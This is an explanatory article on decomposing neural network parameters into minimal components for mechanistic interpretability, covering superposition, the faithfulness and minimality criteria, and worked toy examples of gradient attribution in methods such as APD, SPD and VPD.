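# Decomposing a neural network's parameters into a minimal set of components

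## Why interpretability researchers decompose a network's parameters

Parameter decomposition methods split a trained neural network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. They look for a split in which a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms a network has learned. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give the usual reasons for studying these algorithms. Understanding them might help people predict and design how AI systems behave, and a network that outperforms humans at some task presumably contains knowledge that humans lack.

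### Weights, activations and one long vector

A neural network is mostly matrix multiplication. The input is a list of numbers. A layer multiplies it by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector (the bias), and passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each output is the activation of one neuron, and the next layer repeats the process with another matrix. Without the nonlinear function, a single matrix and bias could replace all the layers. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate layers of this kind (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with attention layers, in which several attention heads carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones.

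A network's parameters are its biases and the entries of its weight matrices. Training sets them and they stay fixed afterwards, whereas the activations differ from one input to the next. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares studying only the activations to reading a program's runtime variables without opening its source code. The analogy makes the parameters seem somewhat more readable than they are, since programmers write source code to be legible, while the weights come from training.

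One can also lay all the entries of all the matrices end to end. A network with 67 million parameters then becomes a single vector with 67 million entries, a point in what researchers call parameter space. This changes nothing about the network, but it makes one question natural. Any other vector of the same length is also a full set of weights for the same architecture, so the trained network might be a sum of several such vectors, each doing one part of the work. (The weights add up in such a sum. Because of the nonlinearities, the outputs in general do not.)

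### Rank, outer products and singular value decomposition

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can vary. A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind apart from the zero matrix, and it is always the outer product uvᵀ of two vectors, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Given an input x, it computes the dot product of v with x and returns u scaled by that number, so it reads along only one direction and writes along only one direction.

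Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices. The standard way of finding such a sum is singular value decomposition (SVD), which uses exactly as many pieces as the rank and keeps the read directions perpendicular to one another, and the write directions likewise. For a small example:

```
[ 3  1 ]     [ 2  2 ]     [  1  -1 ]
[ 1  3 ]  =  [ 2  2 ]  +  [ -1   1 ]
```

The first piece is 4 times the outer product of (1, 1)/√2 with itself, and the second is 2 times the outer product of (1, −1)/√2 with itself. The singular values, 4 and 2, measure how strongly each piece acts.

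Suppose this matrix only ever receives two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). On (1, 0) the correct output is (3, 1), and producing it takes both SVD pieces, which contribute (2, 2) and (1, −1). If the matrix is split into its two columns instead, each input needs only one piece. SVD would be better if the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1), because each would then need only one SVD piece but both columns. The better decomposition therefore depends on the inputs, which the matrix does not specify. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, make the general point that a weight matrix admits many decompositions and that the weights alone do not show which of them matches what the model does with its data. A method for finding the network's own parts therefore has to run the network on inputs as well as examine its weights.

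### Neurons, heads, layers and superposition

The ready-made parts of a network often don't correspond to single jobs. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the first method of this kind, cites evidence that attention heads and layers have a similar problem, with single representations spread over several heads or even several layers. A neuron-by-neuron description of a network is accurate, but the paper objects that it is needlessly long and that its units mix different jobs. Some later work disputes this view of neurons.

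The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space, though there is no universally accepted definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When many features were present at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When features were sparse, so that most were absent from any given input, it stored the extra ones too, in directions that were no longer perpendicular, and with enough sparsity the five directions formed a pentagon.

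A regular pentagon of unit vectors, each representing one feature, shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, then reading along each of the five directions gives 1 for that feature, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the other two. Researchers call the unwanted readings interference. ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' readings but also shrinks the true value to 0.69. If the first and third features are both present with value 1, their readings fall to 0.19 each, while the reading for the second feature, which is absent, is 0.62, so the scheme works only if features rarely occur together.

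Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that features stored at right angles to each other also produce polysemantic neurons if the whole arrangement is rotated away from the neuron axes. They therefore define superposition by the feature directions, which must overlap, and require that a single decoder of a specified type can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

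SVD fails when features are in superposition. The matrix that squeezes five features into two dimensions has rank two, so SVD returns two pieces, while the natural description has five, one per feature. Braun and colleagues reject SVD for this reason and because it handles one matrix at a time, while a mechanism may span several layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) still compares its method to an SVD, but one with more pieces than the rank of the matrix, where each piece groups the parts of the matrix that have similar effects later in the network, taking nonlinearities into account.

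### Decomposing activations, and the complaints about it

Most work on superposition has studied activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network trained on activations recorded from one place in the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers a₁, a₂, …, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder approximates x as a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a learned direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Researchers hope that each direction, or latent, represents one feature, and they have found many latents in language models that people can easily name.

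Researchers have several complaints about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly, and what the model does with the remainder goes unexplained. SAEs also show feature splitting, in which a larger SAE trained on the same activations breaks a feature of the smaller one into several more specific ones, and a still larger one breaks those up again, without any sign of settling on a true list. Goodfire grant that newer designs have made promising progress against splitting. SAEs also don't explain how their directions relate to one another. Braun and colleagues mention a latent for Einstein that pointed in a similar direction to latents for physics, for things German and for famous people. They suspect that it points toward physics because the network applies its physics machinery to whatever lies in that direction, which one could only check by looking at the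 machinery. Good scores may also mean less than they seem to, since Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values came close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

A transcoder is related to the SAE but comes closer to capturing the network's computation, because it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input rather than reconstructing the activations it receives. Like an SAE, it uses a sparse sum of learned directions. It serves as a wider, sparser substitute for the layer, and researchers can trace how latents in one transcoder feed latents in the next. However, its functional form differs from that of the original layer. Attention layers use a softmax and many MLPs use a smooth function called GeLU, and Braun and colleagues argue that sums of simple thresholded functions will imitate these with some error, however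 many latents are allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues make this difference their main objection in the 2026 paper. An engineer cannot learn from a transcoder's latents which weights to change to alter a behaviour, and has little assurance that an explanation based on those latents will hold for inputs unlike the transcoder's training data.

The mismatch of form seems to matter more than the error, because better training can reduce only the error. But methods based on activations and methods based on parameters overlap. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their form of parameter decomposition, and they use activation features to choose among the many ways of splitting a matrix.

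Braun and colleagues also expect parameter components to avoid feature splitting, because the components have to sum to the original weights. Their example is a layer that performs a linear map. In a two-dimensional version, the layer copies its input unchanged, so its matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A transcoder could devote a hundred latents to this layer, one for each of a hundred slightly different input directions, and would then need only one latent per input. A hundred rank-one components cannot do the same, because they would not add up to the layer's matrix. To copy one direction correctly with all the others switched off, a component must have diagonal entries that sum to 1. The diagonals of a hundred such components sum to 100, while the diagonal of the actual matrix sums to 2. The argument assumes a purely linear layer and exact copying, and it weakens wherever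 a later nonlinearity removes small errors, as ReLU does in the pentagon, so the amount of splitting in a real language model has to be measured.

### Three aims and three methods

A parameter vector can be split into a sum in more than one way, as the small matrix above showed, so a method needs a standard for choosing between splits. Braun and colleagues took theirs from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest. Their first aim, faithfulness, is for the components to sum to the original network's parameters. The second, minimality, is to need as few components as possible to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input. The third, simplicity, is for each component to involve as little computational machinery as possible, which in practice means low rank and few layers.

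None of the three criteria is much use without the others. In AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, a podcast interview from June 2025, Sharkey gives the example of a "decomposition" with a single component, the entire network. It is perfectly faithful and never needs more than one component for any input, but it explains nothing about the network. Minimality also assumes that networks don't use all of their machinery on every input. If they did, there would be no parts that could be removed on some inputs without changing the output. For example, if a language model stores the fact that the sky is blue, one should be able to delete the weights that store it without changing the model's output on a text about tax law.

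In the same interview, Sharkey said the first method came from two lines of thought at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He had done early work on SAEs and was growing dissatisfied with them, while Lucius Bushnaq was looking for a theoretical basis for decomposing networks. When the host suggested that the result was almost a sparse autoencoder for the network itself, Sharkey agreed that there were many parallels. Both are meant to describe something with as few objects as possible, but parameter decomposition describes the network's computations, while an SAE describes their results.

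Dan Braun, Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey published that first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. They tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and said it needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to use on anything larger. Each component was a full parameter vector, so it took up as much memory as the whole network. In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which replaced the full-sized components with rank-one pieces of single matrices. SPD also replaced gradient estimates of each component's importance with learned scores, which it tested by deleting components at random.

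In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which searches for the most damaging deletions instead of relying only on random ones. They used it to decompose an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Two offshoots followed within months. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced the computation needed by decomposing only the mechanisms that handle a chosen set of inputs. Cao and colleagues applied their activation-based variant to single weight matrices in pretrained models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters.

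## What counts as a component and when an input uses it

A parameter component is a vector with the same shape as the full set of parameters of the target network, the trained network that researchers want to decompose. If the target network has N parameters and θ* is the vector that lists them all, then each of the components P₁, P₂, …, P_C is also a list of N numbers, and together they must satisfy

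```
θ* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C
```

This is the sum condition, which Braun and colleagues call faithfulness. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call it parameter faithfulness, because they also use "faithfulness" for a requirement about removing components. The researcher chooses C, the number of components.

### What the sum condition allows

A component can be zero almost everywhere, and its nonzero entries may lie in one matrix or span several layers. An entry can have the opposite sign from the weight it contributes to. For example, a weight of 2 could be the sum of 3 in one component and −1 in another. SVD does the same thing when it splits the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) into two parts whose top-right entries are 2 and −1, which sum to 1. Some earlier work instead gave each weight a number between 0 and 1 that set how much of it to keep. Braun and colleagues object that this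 favours parts that line up with individual neurons or weights, since the parts that training produces may not line up that way.

APD and SPD train the components to sum approximately to θ* by penalising the squared difference between θ* and their total. VPD also penalises the difference, but it keeps the remainder for each matrix as an extra Δ-component, so the total is exact.

The sum condition alone can't show whether a decomposition is good. Sharkey's single component, the entire network, satisfies it, and so does a list of random vectors if the last one is chosen to make the total match the network's weights. For a network with N weights, the condition gives N equations, one per weight, but C components have CN entries. With five components and ten weights, 40 of the 50 entries are free.

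### Why look in parameter space

Gradient descent trains a network by changing its parameter vector, so whatever the network has learned to do must be somewhere in that vector. Braun and colleagues therefore look for mechanisms in parameter space.

They also list what a space of possible mechanisms should contain. It should range from a mechanism that does everything the network does to one that does nothing, which in parameter space are θ* and the zero vector. (They suggest that a vector lies "in between" if it is shorter than θ* and has a positive cosine similarity with it, meaning the angle between them is less than 90 degrees.) The space should include mechanisms that use many neurons, attention heads or layers at once. It should also allow more mechanisms than neurons, since networks seem to compute in superposition. Some mechanisms may work on several dimensions together, such as one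 that rotates a two-dimensional representation, which no single rank-one matrix can do.

A vector with an entry for every weight can meet all of these requirements, so parameter space can represent the mechanisms. Every method of this kind also assumes that the mechanisms combine by addition, which doesn't follow from this and is more doubtful.

### Five components in two dimensions

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which squeezes five features into two dimensions, is small enough to decompose by hand. It multiplies five input numbers by a matrix W to get two hidden activations, multiplies those by the transpose Wᵀ to get five numbers again, adds a bias b and applies ReLU:

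```
output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)
```

In the idealised pentagon described earlier, the columns of W are the five unit vectors, and every bias is −0.309, which is minus the cosine of 72 degrees. (A trained network would have less tidy numbers.) The matrix is then

```
W = [ 1   0.309  -0.809  -0.809   0.309 ]
    [ 0   0.951   0.588  -0.588  -0.951 ]
```

Suppose that only feature 1 is on, with value 1. The product WᵀWx then gives the five readings from before, and the bias and the ReLU remove the unwanted ones:

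```
WᵀWx          =  ( 1,      0.309,  -0.809,  -0.809,   0.309 )
after bias    =  ( 0.691,  0,      -1.118,  -1.118,   0     )
after ReLU    =  ( 0.691,  0,       0,       0,       0     )
```

Now keep only the first column. Let Z₁ be the matrix that has the first column of W in its place and zeros in the other four columns, and put Z₁ wherever W occurs:

```
Z₁ᵀZ₁x        =  ( 1,      0,       0,       0,       0     )
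after bias    =  ( 0.691, -0.309,  -0.309,  -0.309,  -0.309 )
after ReLU    =  ( 0.691,  0,       0,       0,       0     )
```

The numbers before the ReLU differ, but the outputs are the same. On this input, the network needs only its first column (and the bias, which is always on, as in APD). By symmetry, when any other feature occurs alone, the network needs only that feature's column.

The five matrices Z₁ to Z₅ add up to W, so they satisfy the sum condition. Each has rank one because it is the outer product of a column of W and a one-hot vector. Z₁ reads the first input and writes along the direction of W's first column in the hidden space. Its transpose, in the second half of the network, reads along that direction and writes to the first output. Braun and colleagues therefore take these matrices as the model's true mechanisms, and APD learns components close to them.

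The components also lie between W and zero in the sense that the APD paper suggests. Each has length 1, compared with about 2.24 for W, and a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with W. The components are at right angles to one another in parameter space, which has ten dimensions here, even though the two-dimensional hidden space can't hold five directions at right angles. Braun and colleagues don't expect crowding in parameter space in general, because a network's number of parameters limits how many mechanisms it can hold. The five overlapping directions in the hidden space can still be read off the components, since each component writes along one of them.

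W has rank two, so SVD gives at most two parts, which here can be the two rows of W. Column 1 lies along the horizontal axis, so feature 1 needs only the top row. Feature 2 needs both rows. When feature 2 is active, the top row alone gives zero for every output, and the bottom row alone gives about 0.60 for feature 2 and a false 0.25 for feature 3. The two singular values are equal, so SVD could also return another perpendicular pair of directions. But the columns of W point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and no two of them are perpendicular, so at most one feature can use only a single part.

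The same model shows that components can match a network's behaviour without matching its weights. Rotating all five columns of W by the same angle changes W but not the dot products between columns, so the network computes the same function. The rotated columns would reproduce the original network's behaviour one by one, but they would not add up to its weights.

A decomposition also has to reproduce the target network's mistakes. If features 1 and 3 both have value 1, the full network outputs 0 for each of them and 0.309 for feature 2, which is absent. With only columns 1 and 3, the network outputs 0 for every feature. Matching the full network also requires column 2, so this input uses three components even though it has two features. Such inputs are rare if the features are sparse, and on average an input still uses fewer components with the five columns than with SVD.

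### Removing components together or in any combination

Minimality depends on what it means for an input to use a component. Braun and colleagues define an inactive component in two ways, one weak and one strict. Both definitions rely on ablation, which means removing a component from the weights, or scaling it down, for one run of the network.

For the weak definition, take an input x and give each component a switch s_c(x), which is 1 if the component stays and 0 if it goes. Add up the components that stay and run the network with those weights. The others are inactive in the weak sense if

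```
κ(x) = s₁(x)P₁ + s₂(x)P₂ + … + s_C(x)P_C
f(x | κ(x)) ≈ f(x | θ*)
```

where f(x | θ) is the output of the network with weights θ on input x. In other words, one can remove all of the unused components together. A good decomposition would have only a few switches at 1 on any one input.

The strict definition also covers removing only some of the unused components, or removing them partly. It replaces each switch with a multiplier γ_c(x, t) that changes monotonically from 1 at t = 0 to s_c(x) at t = 1. The output must stay approximately the same at every t, for every choice of such curves. The multiplier stays at 1 for a component that is kept, while for an unused component it falls to 0, whether early, late or gradually, and independently of the others. The curves therefore pass through every possible combination of multipliers for the unused components.

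The strict definition is much stronger than the weak one. With 20 unused components, the weak definition tests only the combination in which all 20 are removed. The strict definition covers 1,048,576 combinations in which each is either fully present or fully absent, and infinitely many more in which some are partly present. Nobody can test them all, so APD estimates each component's effect from gradients, while SPD and VPD test sampled values of the multipliers, which are called masks. Bushnaq and colleagues call the strict requirement mechanistic faithfulness. They word it as a requirement that every set of components that includes the important ones be enough to compute the output.

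The pentagon passes the strict test exactly when one feature is on. Suppose again that this is feature 1, and multiply each of the other columns by its own mask m between 0 and 1. Outputs 2 and 5 are then ReLU(0.309m − 0.309), and outputs 3 and 4 are ReLU(−0.809m − 0.309). All four are zero for any such m, and the first output remains 0.691. The unused columns do respond to the input, but the bias and the ReLU remove their effect on the output.

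### Components that cancel

Consider a network whose output is a single number, the sum of contributions from three components. On some input, component A contributes 5, component B contributes −5 and component C contributes 1.

| What is left | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 |
| C only | 1 |
| B and C | −4 |
| A and C | 6 |
| half of A, all of B and C | −1.5 |

Removing A and B together does not change the output, so under the weak definition they are inactive and the input uses only C. Removing either A or B alone changes the output a lot, so the input uses all three under the strict definition.

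Partial removal alone is not enough for the test to catch this; the two multipliers must also vary independently. If A and B were scaled down by the same factor, their contributions would keep cancelling all the way to zero, and the output would stay at 1.

Two components that cancel on this input should both count if they are separate parts of the network, because each is doing something that a description without them would miss. If they cancel on every input, it makes sense to merge them into one component that contributes 0. Removing any amount of that component then changes nothing, so the input uses only C even under the strict definition.

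SPD and VPD apply the strict test to subcomponents, the rank-one pieces of single matrices, which causes a difficulty when subcomponents are merged into components. If A and B are subcomponents of the same component, the whole component may be removable even though neither A nor B is removable alone, and both then count as in use. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that testing subcomponents is stricter than testing whole components.

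### Unrelated experts and a remainder

Braun and colleagues show that anyone can deliberately produce the problem in the cancellation example for a whole network, using a decomposition unrelated to how the network works.

Suppose the target network can do several tasks. For each task, train a separate expert network of the same architecture that does that task as well as the target network does, without looking at the target's weights. Let the components P₁ to P_{C−1} be the weights of these experts, and define one more component as the remainder:

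```
P_C = θ* − (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_{C−1})
```

The components now add up to θ*, whatever the experts' weights are. On an input from any of the tasks, we can switch off every component except that task's expert and still get the right output. The decomposition therefore satisfies both the sum condition and the weak definition, with only one component in use per input. It is close to ideal by those standards, but we learn nothing from it about the target network's mechanisms.

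A network with two weights is enough to see why the strict definition excludes this. Let the output be the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. Both weights of the target network are 1, and it only ever receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Expert 1 has to be right only on (1, 0), so its second weight can be anything, and similarly for expert 2:

| Component | First weight | Second weight |
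|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Expert 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Remainder | −5 | −7 |
| Sum (the target network) | 1 | 1 |

On the input (1, 0), expert 1 alone outputs 1, which is correct. But expert 2 contributes 5 and the remainder contributes −5, like components A and B above. Removing only the remainder changes the output to 6, and removing only expert 2 changes it to −4. The natural decomposition into the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) avoids this problem because the unused component contributes nothing on each input.

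In a real network, the failure would be harder to predict but probably at least as severe. Removing only the remainder leaves the sum of several unrelated networks' weights, and there is no reason to expect that sum to perform any of the tasks.

The problem with the weak definition is that choosing which components to turn on can do part of the network's computation. A person or an auxiliary program has to pick the right component for each input. In an extreme case, each component could ignore its input and output one fixed answer, so picking the component would amount to solving the task. The choice matters much less when the unused components may be turned back on at any strength, because the output has to be right even if most of the components are on.

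The remainder trick also undermines the argument that parameter decomposition should avoid feature splitting, unless the strict definition is used. In the earlier example of a layer that copies its two-dimensional input, a hundred rank-one components for evenly spaced directions add up to 50 times the layer's matrix. Adding a remainder equal to −49 times that matrix corrects the sum, and under the weak definition each of the hundred inputs would then use only one component. The strict definition rules this out, because removing only the remainder makes the output 50 times too large. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the method not to split features because it requires that unused components be removable in any combination.

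VPD's Δ-component has the same formula as the remainder, but it doesn't allow the trick, because VPD always treats it as unused and applies the strict test to it. The output has to stay the same whether the Δ-component is fully present, partly present or absent, so a remainder that cancels the errors of other components would fail.

The strict definition still allows more than one decomposition. The whole network passes as a single component because there is nothing left to remove. In the pentagon, merging columns 1 and 2 into one component would also pass. The merger would even reduce the number of components used, since an input with both features on would use one instead of two. The simplicity requirement is needed to keep the columns separate, because the merged matrix has rank two.

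If components are redundant, an input may have more than one smallest set of components. Suppose a network can produce the correct output with either of two components, and having both makes no difference. Keeping either one and removing the other, partly or fully, satisfies the strict definition. A component is therefore "inactive" only relative to the components that are kept.

### The assumption of parameter linearity

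Braun and colleagues call a method linear parameter decomposition if it looks for components that at least approximately satisfy both the sum condition and the strict definition of inactivity. Such methods can find a network's mechanisms only if the network stores them as vectors that add up to its weights and that one can freely remove on inputs where they aren't needed. Braun and colleagues call this the assumption of parameter linearity.

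The assumption concerns how a network stores its mechanisms if it has a definite set of them, but doesn't guarantee that such a set exists. It could fail if two tasks depended on the same weights and removing one task's share always disturbed the other. A method would then have to put both tasks in one component or accept errors. Braun and colleagues report that the assumption holds approximately in their toy networks and regard whether it holds in larger ones as an empirical question.

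Their theoretical support comes from work on computation in superposition, where a network computes more functions than it has neurons. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes how to pack many small networks, each with its own task, into one large network that has too few neurons to give each small network separate ones. This works only if few of the tasks come up at once. Some of the original mathematics was wrong because the noise built up too quickly across layers, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* fixes this with a modified construction.

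The modified version packs T small networks with d neurons per layer into a large network with D neurons per layer, where Td is greater than D. Each small neuron gets copies on several large neurons, and any two small neurons from different networks have at most one large neuron in common. From the second layer on, the large network's weight matrix is

```
W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T
```

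Here w₁ is the weight matrix of the first small network in that layer. U₁ recovers the small network's activations by averaging over their copies in the previous layer, and E₁ writes the results to the copies in the current layer. Each term is one component, a matrix the size of the large network's weight matrix that holds the weights of one small network, so the sum condition holds by construction.

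The strict definition also holds approximately. The construction assumes that the neurons of an idle small network are at zero and that a little noise doesn't switch them on. The idle network's term then contributes only noise, so scaling it down by any amount has little effect. Braun and colleagues expect the resulting change to be about as large as the noise that superposition already causes in the target network's output.

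That noise limits how many small networks fit. Signals from active networks leak into the weights of idle ones, which pass them back as errors in the next layer. If up to z small networks are active at once, the maximum number that fit is roughly D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors. With D = 1,000, d = 10 and z = 1, this gives 10,000, whereas only 100 would fit if each needed its own neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a related result for circuits of logic gates. Adding error-correcting layers lets a deep network of width n imitate circuits of width around n^1.5.

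The constants these formulas omit matter a great deal. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework with hand-coded weights that perform many two-dimensional rotations, each only under a certain condition. According to a comment under the post, the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, which leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. For D = 1,000 and d = 10, that threshold allows only 40 small networks, fewer than the 100 that would fit without superposition. The large network has to be more than 250 times as wide as the small ones before superposition increases the number that fit.

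This shows that people can build a network that satisfies parameter linearity, but not that training produces one. The construction adds the small networks' weights together, so parameter linearity is built in. It also assumes that the small networks' weights are uncorrelated, which seems unlikely for tasks as closely related as those of a language model. *Circuits in Superposition* warns that real networks probably don't work exactly like the construction, and that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the way that would encourage networks to learn such circuits.

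## Gradient attribution, top-k selection and output matching

APD starts with components that have random values and adjusts them over thousands of training steps, while the target network's weights stay fixed. At each step, it estimates how much each component matters for each input, switches off all but the highest-scoring ones, and trains those to reproduce the target network's output on their own.

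### One training step

A step uses a batch of inputs, usually 2,048 in the experiments of Braun and colleagues, and goes as follows:

1. Run the target network on each input x to get its output, f(x | θ*).
2. Run one backward pass for each number in the output. A backward pass computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which that number would change if each weight changed slightly.
3. Use the gradients to calculate an attribution for each component, an estimate of how much the output would change without it.
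4. Keep the k components with the largest attributions and add them up. The sum is κ(x), the reduced set of weights that appeared in the weak definition of an inactive component.
5. Run the network on x again with κ(x) as its weights.
6. Compute the losses and change the components slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

The total is a weighted sum of three losses:

```
total loss = faithfulness + β × output matching + α × simplicity
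```

The faithfulness loss is the squared-difference penalty that enforces the sum condition. The output-matching loss compares the outputs of the two forward passes. Braun and colleagues call it the minimality loss, although it measures error, and the small value of k limits the number of components. The simplicity loss penalises high rank in the kept components.

The two-weight network from the previous section, with both weights equal to 1, shows how these steps separate two mechanisms. Suppose that partway through training there are two components, (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7), and that k is 1. On the input (1, 0), their attributions are 0.8 and 0.2, so APD keeps the first component. That component alone outputs 0.8 instead of 1, and the output-matching loss pushes its first weight up. With a learning rate of 0.1, equal loss weights and no simplicity loss, the first weights change like this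 if the same input comes up repeatedly:

| Steps taken | Component 1 | Component 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.2 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.864 | 0.192 | 1.056 |
| Many | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the first step the sum is too large, so the faithfulness loss reduces both components. The first entry of component 1 recovers because the output-matching loss keeps increasing it, while the first entry of component 2 gets no such increase and falls to zero. On the input (0, 1), component 2 has the larger attribution and takes over the second weight in the same way. Training ends with the natural decomposition, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

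In the AXRP interview, Sharkey described the same process for two components that share one feature. The one that is slightly ahead is selected and updated, which increases its lead. But the outcome depends on where the components start. If they had started at (0.8, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.3), component 1 would have been selected on both inputs and become the whole network, (1, 1), with component 2 at zero. The sum of the components and the outputs would then match the original network exactly, and only the simplicity loss could penalize the result.

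Sharkey described the first forward pass as using the sum of the components, whereas the paper takes the gradients from the target network itself. The two sets of gradients are nearly the same once the components sum to the target network's weights, but they can be very different early in training. Braun and colleagues used the components' own gradients for their smallest toy model, which had five features and two hidden dimensions, but found that this didn't help elsewhere.

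### The attribution formula

For a network with d outputs, the attribution of component c on input x is

```
A_c(x) = √( (1/d) × Σ_o ( ∇f_o(x | θ*) · P_c )² )
```

Here ∇f_o is the gradient of output o with respect to all the weights. The dot product multiplies each weight's gradient by the component's entry for that weight and adds up the results. The formula then takes the root mean square over the outputs.

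The dot product estimates the effect of an ablation. Removing component c moves the weights from θ* to θ* − P_c. If output o kept changing at its initial rate along that path, it would fall by exactly ∇f_o · P_c. The rate usually changes, so the dot product is only a first-order estimate. One can also see it as the effect of reducing the component's mask very slightly from 1, scaled up as if the mask had gone to 0.

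Squaring before averaging prevents effects on different outputs from cancelling. If a component raises one output by 3 and lowers another by 3, the effects sum to zero, but their root mean square is 3.

The main advantage of gradients is that the same set can be used to score every component. After the backward passes, scoring another component takes only a few more dot products. Removing components one at a time would take a forward pass per component for every input. Trying every combination of 130 components, the number Braun and colleagues used in one experiment, would take about 10³⁹ forward passes per input.

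### When the estimate is exact

If the output is a linear function of the weights, as in the two-weight network, its rate of change is constant and the estimate is exact. On the input (1, 0), the gradient is also (1, 0), so each component's attribution is the size of its first weight.

This is enough to expose the decomposition into unrelated experts from the previous section. Its components were (1, 7), (5, 1) and a remainder of (−5, −7), and on this input their attributions are 1, 5 and 5. With k set to 1, APD would keep expert 2 or the remainder and output 5 or −5 instead of the correct 1. The loss would be large, so training would move the components away from this arrangement. Gradients can therefore detect components that cancel, even though APD removes all the low-scoring components together, as in the weak definition.

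For the gradient estimate to be exact, the output has to be linear in the weights, which is a stronger condition than being linear in the input. Suppose a two-layer network computes w₂w₁x, with both weights equal to 1, and a single component contains both weights. On the input 1, removing the component changes the output from 1 to 0. The gradient estimate of this change is 2, because it adds the effects of removing each weight while the other stays in place.

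The pentagon network has the same property, since it uses W once to compress the features and again to recover them. If only feature 1 is on, with value 1, the dot product for column 1 and the first output is 2, but the true change is 0.691. All the other columns have an attribution of zero because the ReLUs they could affect are off (using the convention that ReLU has zero slope at zero). So APD would rank the columns correctly despite overestimating the effect of the first one.

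A slightly different bias makes the estimate worse. If each bias were −0.300 rather than −0.309, output 2 would be 0.009, just above the threshold. Removing column 2 would then change that output by only 0.009, but the gradient estimate would be 0.309, more than thirty times as much. Such interference can give components a high attribution on inputs where they do almost nothing.

### When the estimate fails

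Underestimating a component's importance is more worrying than overestimating it, because the component may be switched off when the network's output depends on it. Underestimation happens when part of the network is saturated, meaning that small changes to its input have almost no effect on its output.

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a number between 0 and 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Consider a network with a single weight of 10 whose output is the sigmoid of the weight times the input. Split the weight into two components, 9 and 1, and let the input be 1.

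| | Gradient estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 9 | 0.0004 | 0.27 |
| Remove the 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00008 |

The slope of the sigmoid at 10 is about 0.000045, so the estimated effect of removing the 9 is 9 times that, or 0.0004. Removing it actually leaves a weight of 1 and lowers the output from 0.99995 to 0.73, a drop more than 600 times as large as the estimate.

The attributions still rank these two components correctly, so the error would be harmless if top-k selection compared only these two. In a larger network, it also compares them with components that affect other outputs. A component that changes an unsaturated output by 0.001 would rank above the 9, even though removing the 9 changes the network's output far more.

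Attention layers contain a similar function, the softmax, which turns scores for the earlier positions in a text into weights that sum to 1. When one position gets nearly all the weight, the softmax is saturated. Small changes to the scores then barely affect the weights, but a large change can shift attention to another position. Braun and colleagues cite earlier studies that found gradient attribution reasonably accurate in many cases but unreliable when a softmax saturates. On AXRP, Sharkey gave the same example and said the researchers were not committed to using gradients.

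A ReLU that is off causes a different problem. Suppose a network computes ReLU(wx), where w is −2 and the input is 1, and its components are A = 1 and B = −3. The output and the gradient are both zero, so both components get an attribution of zero. But B keeps the neuron off, and removing B alone would change the output from 0 to 1, so B is in use under the strict definition. APD could discard both components and still get the right output, so the second forward pass would not reveal the mistake. Unlike in the linear network, two components that cancel can go undetected here.

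Braun and colleagues suggest integrated gradients as one remedy, which average the gradient over the whole path from the component being present to it being absent. In the sigmoid example, the slope where the 9 is absent is 0.197, over 4,000 times the slope where it is present, and averaging over enough points recovers the true change of 0.27. However, each point requires more backward passes and every component has its own path, so the method loses most of the computational advantage of using gradients. They also suggest learning a mask for each component on each input, and SPD later used a version of this with its learned importance scores.

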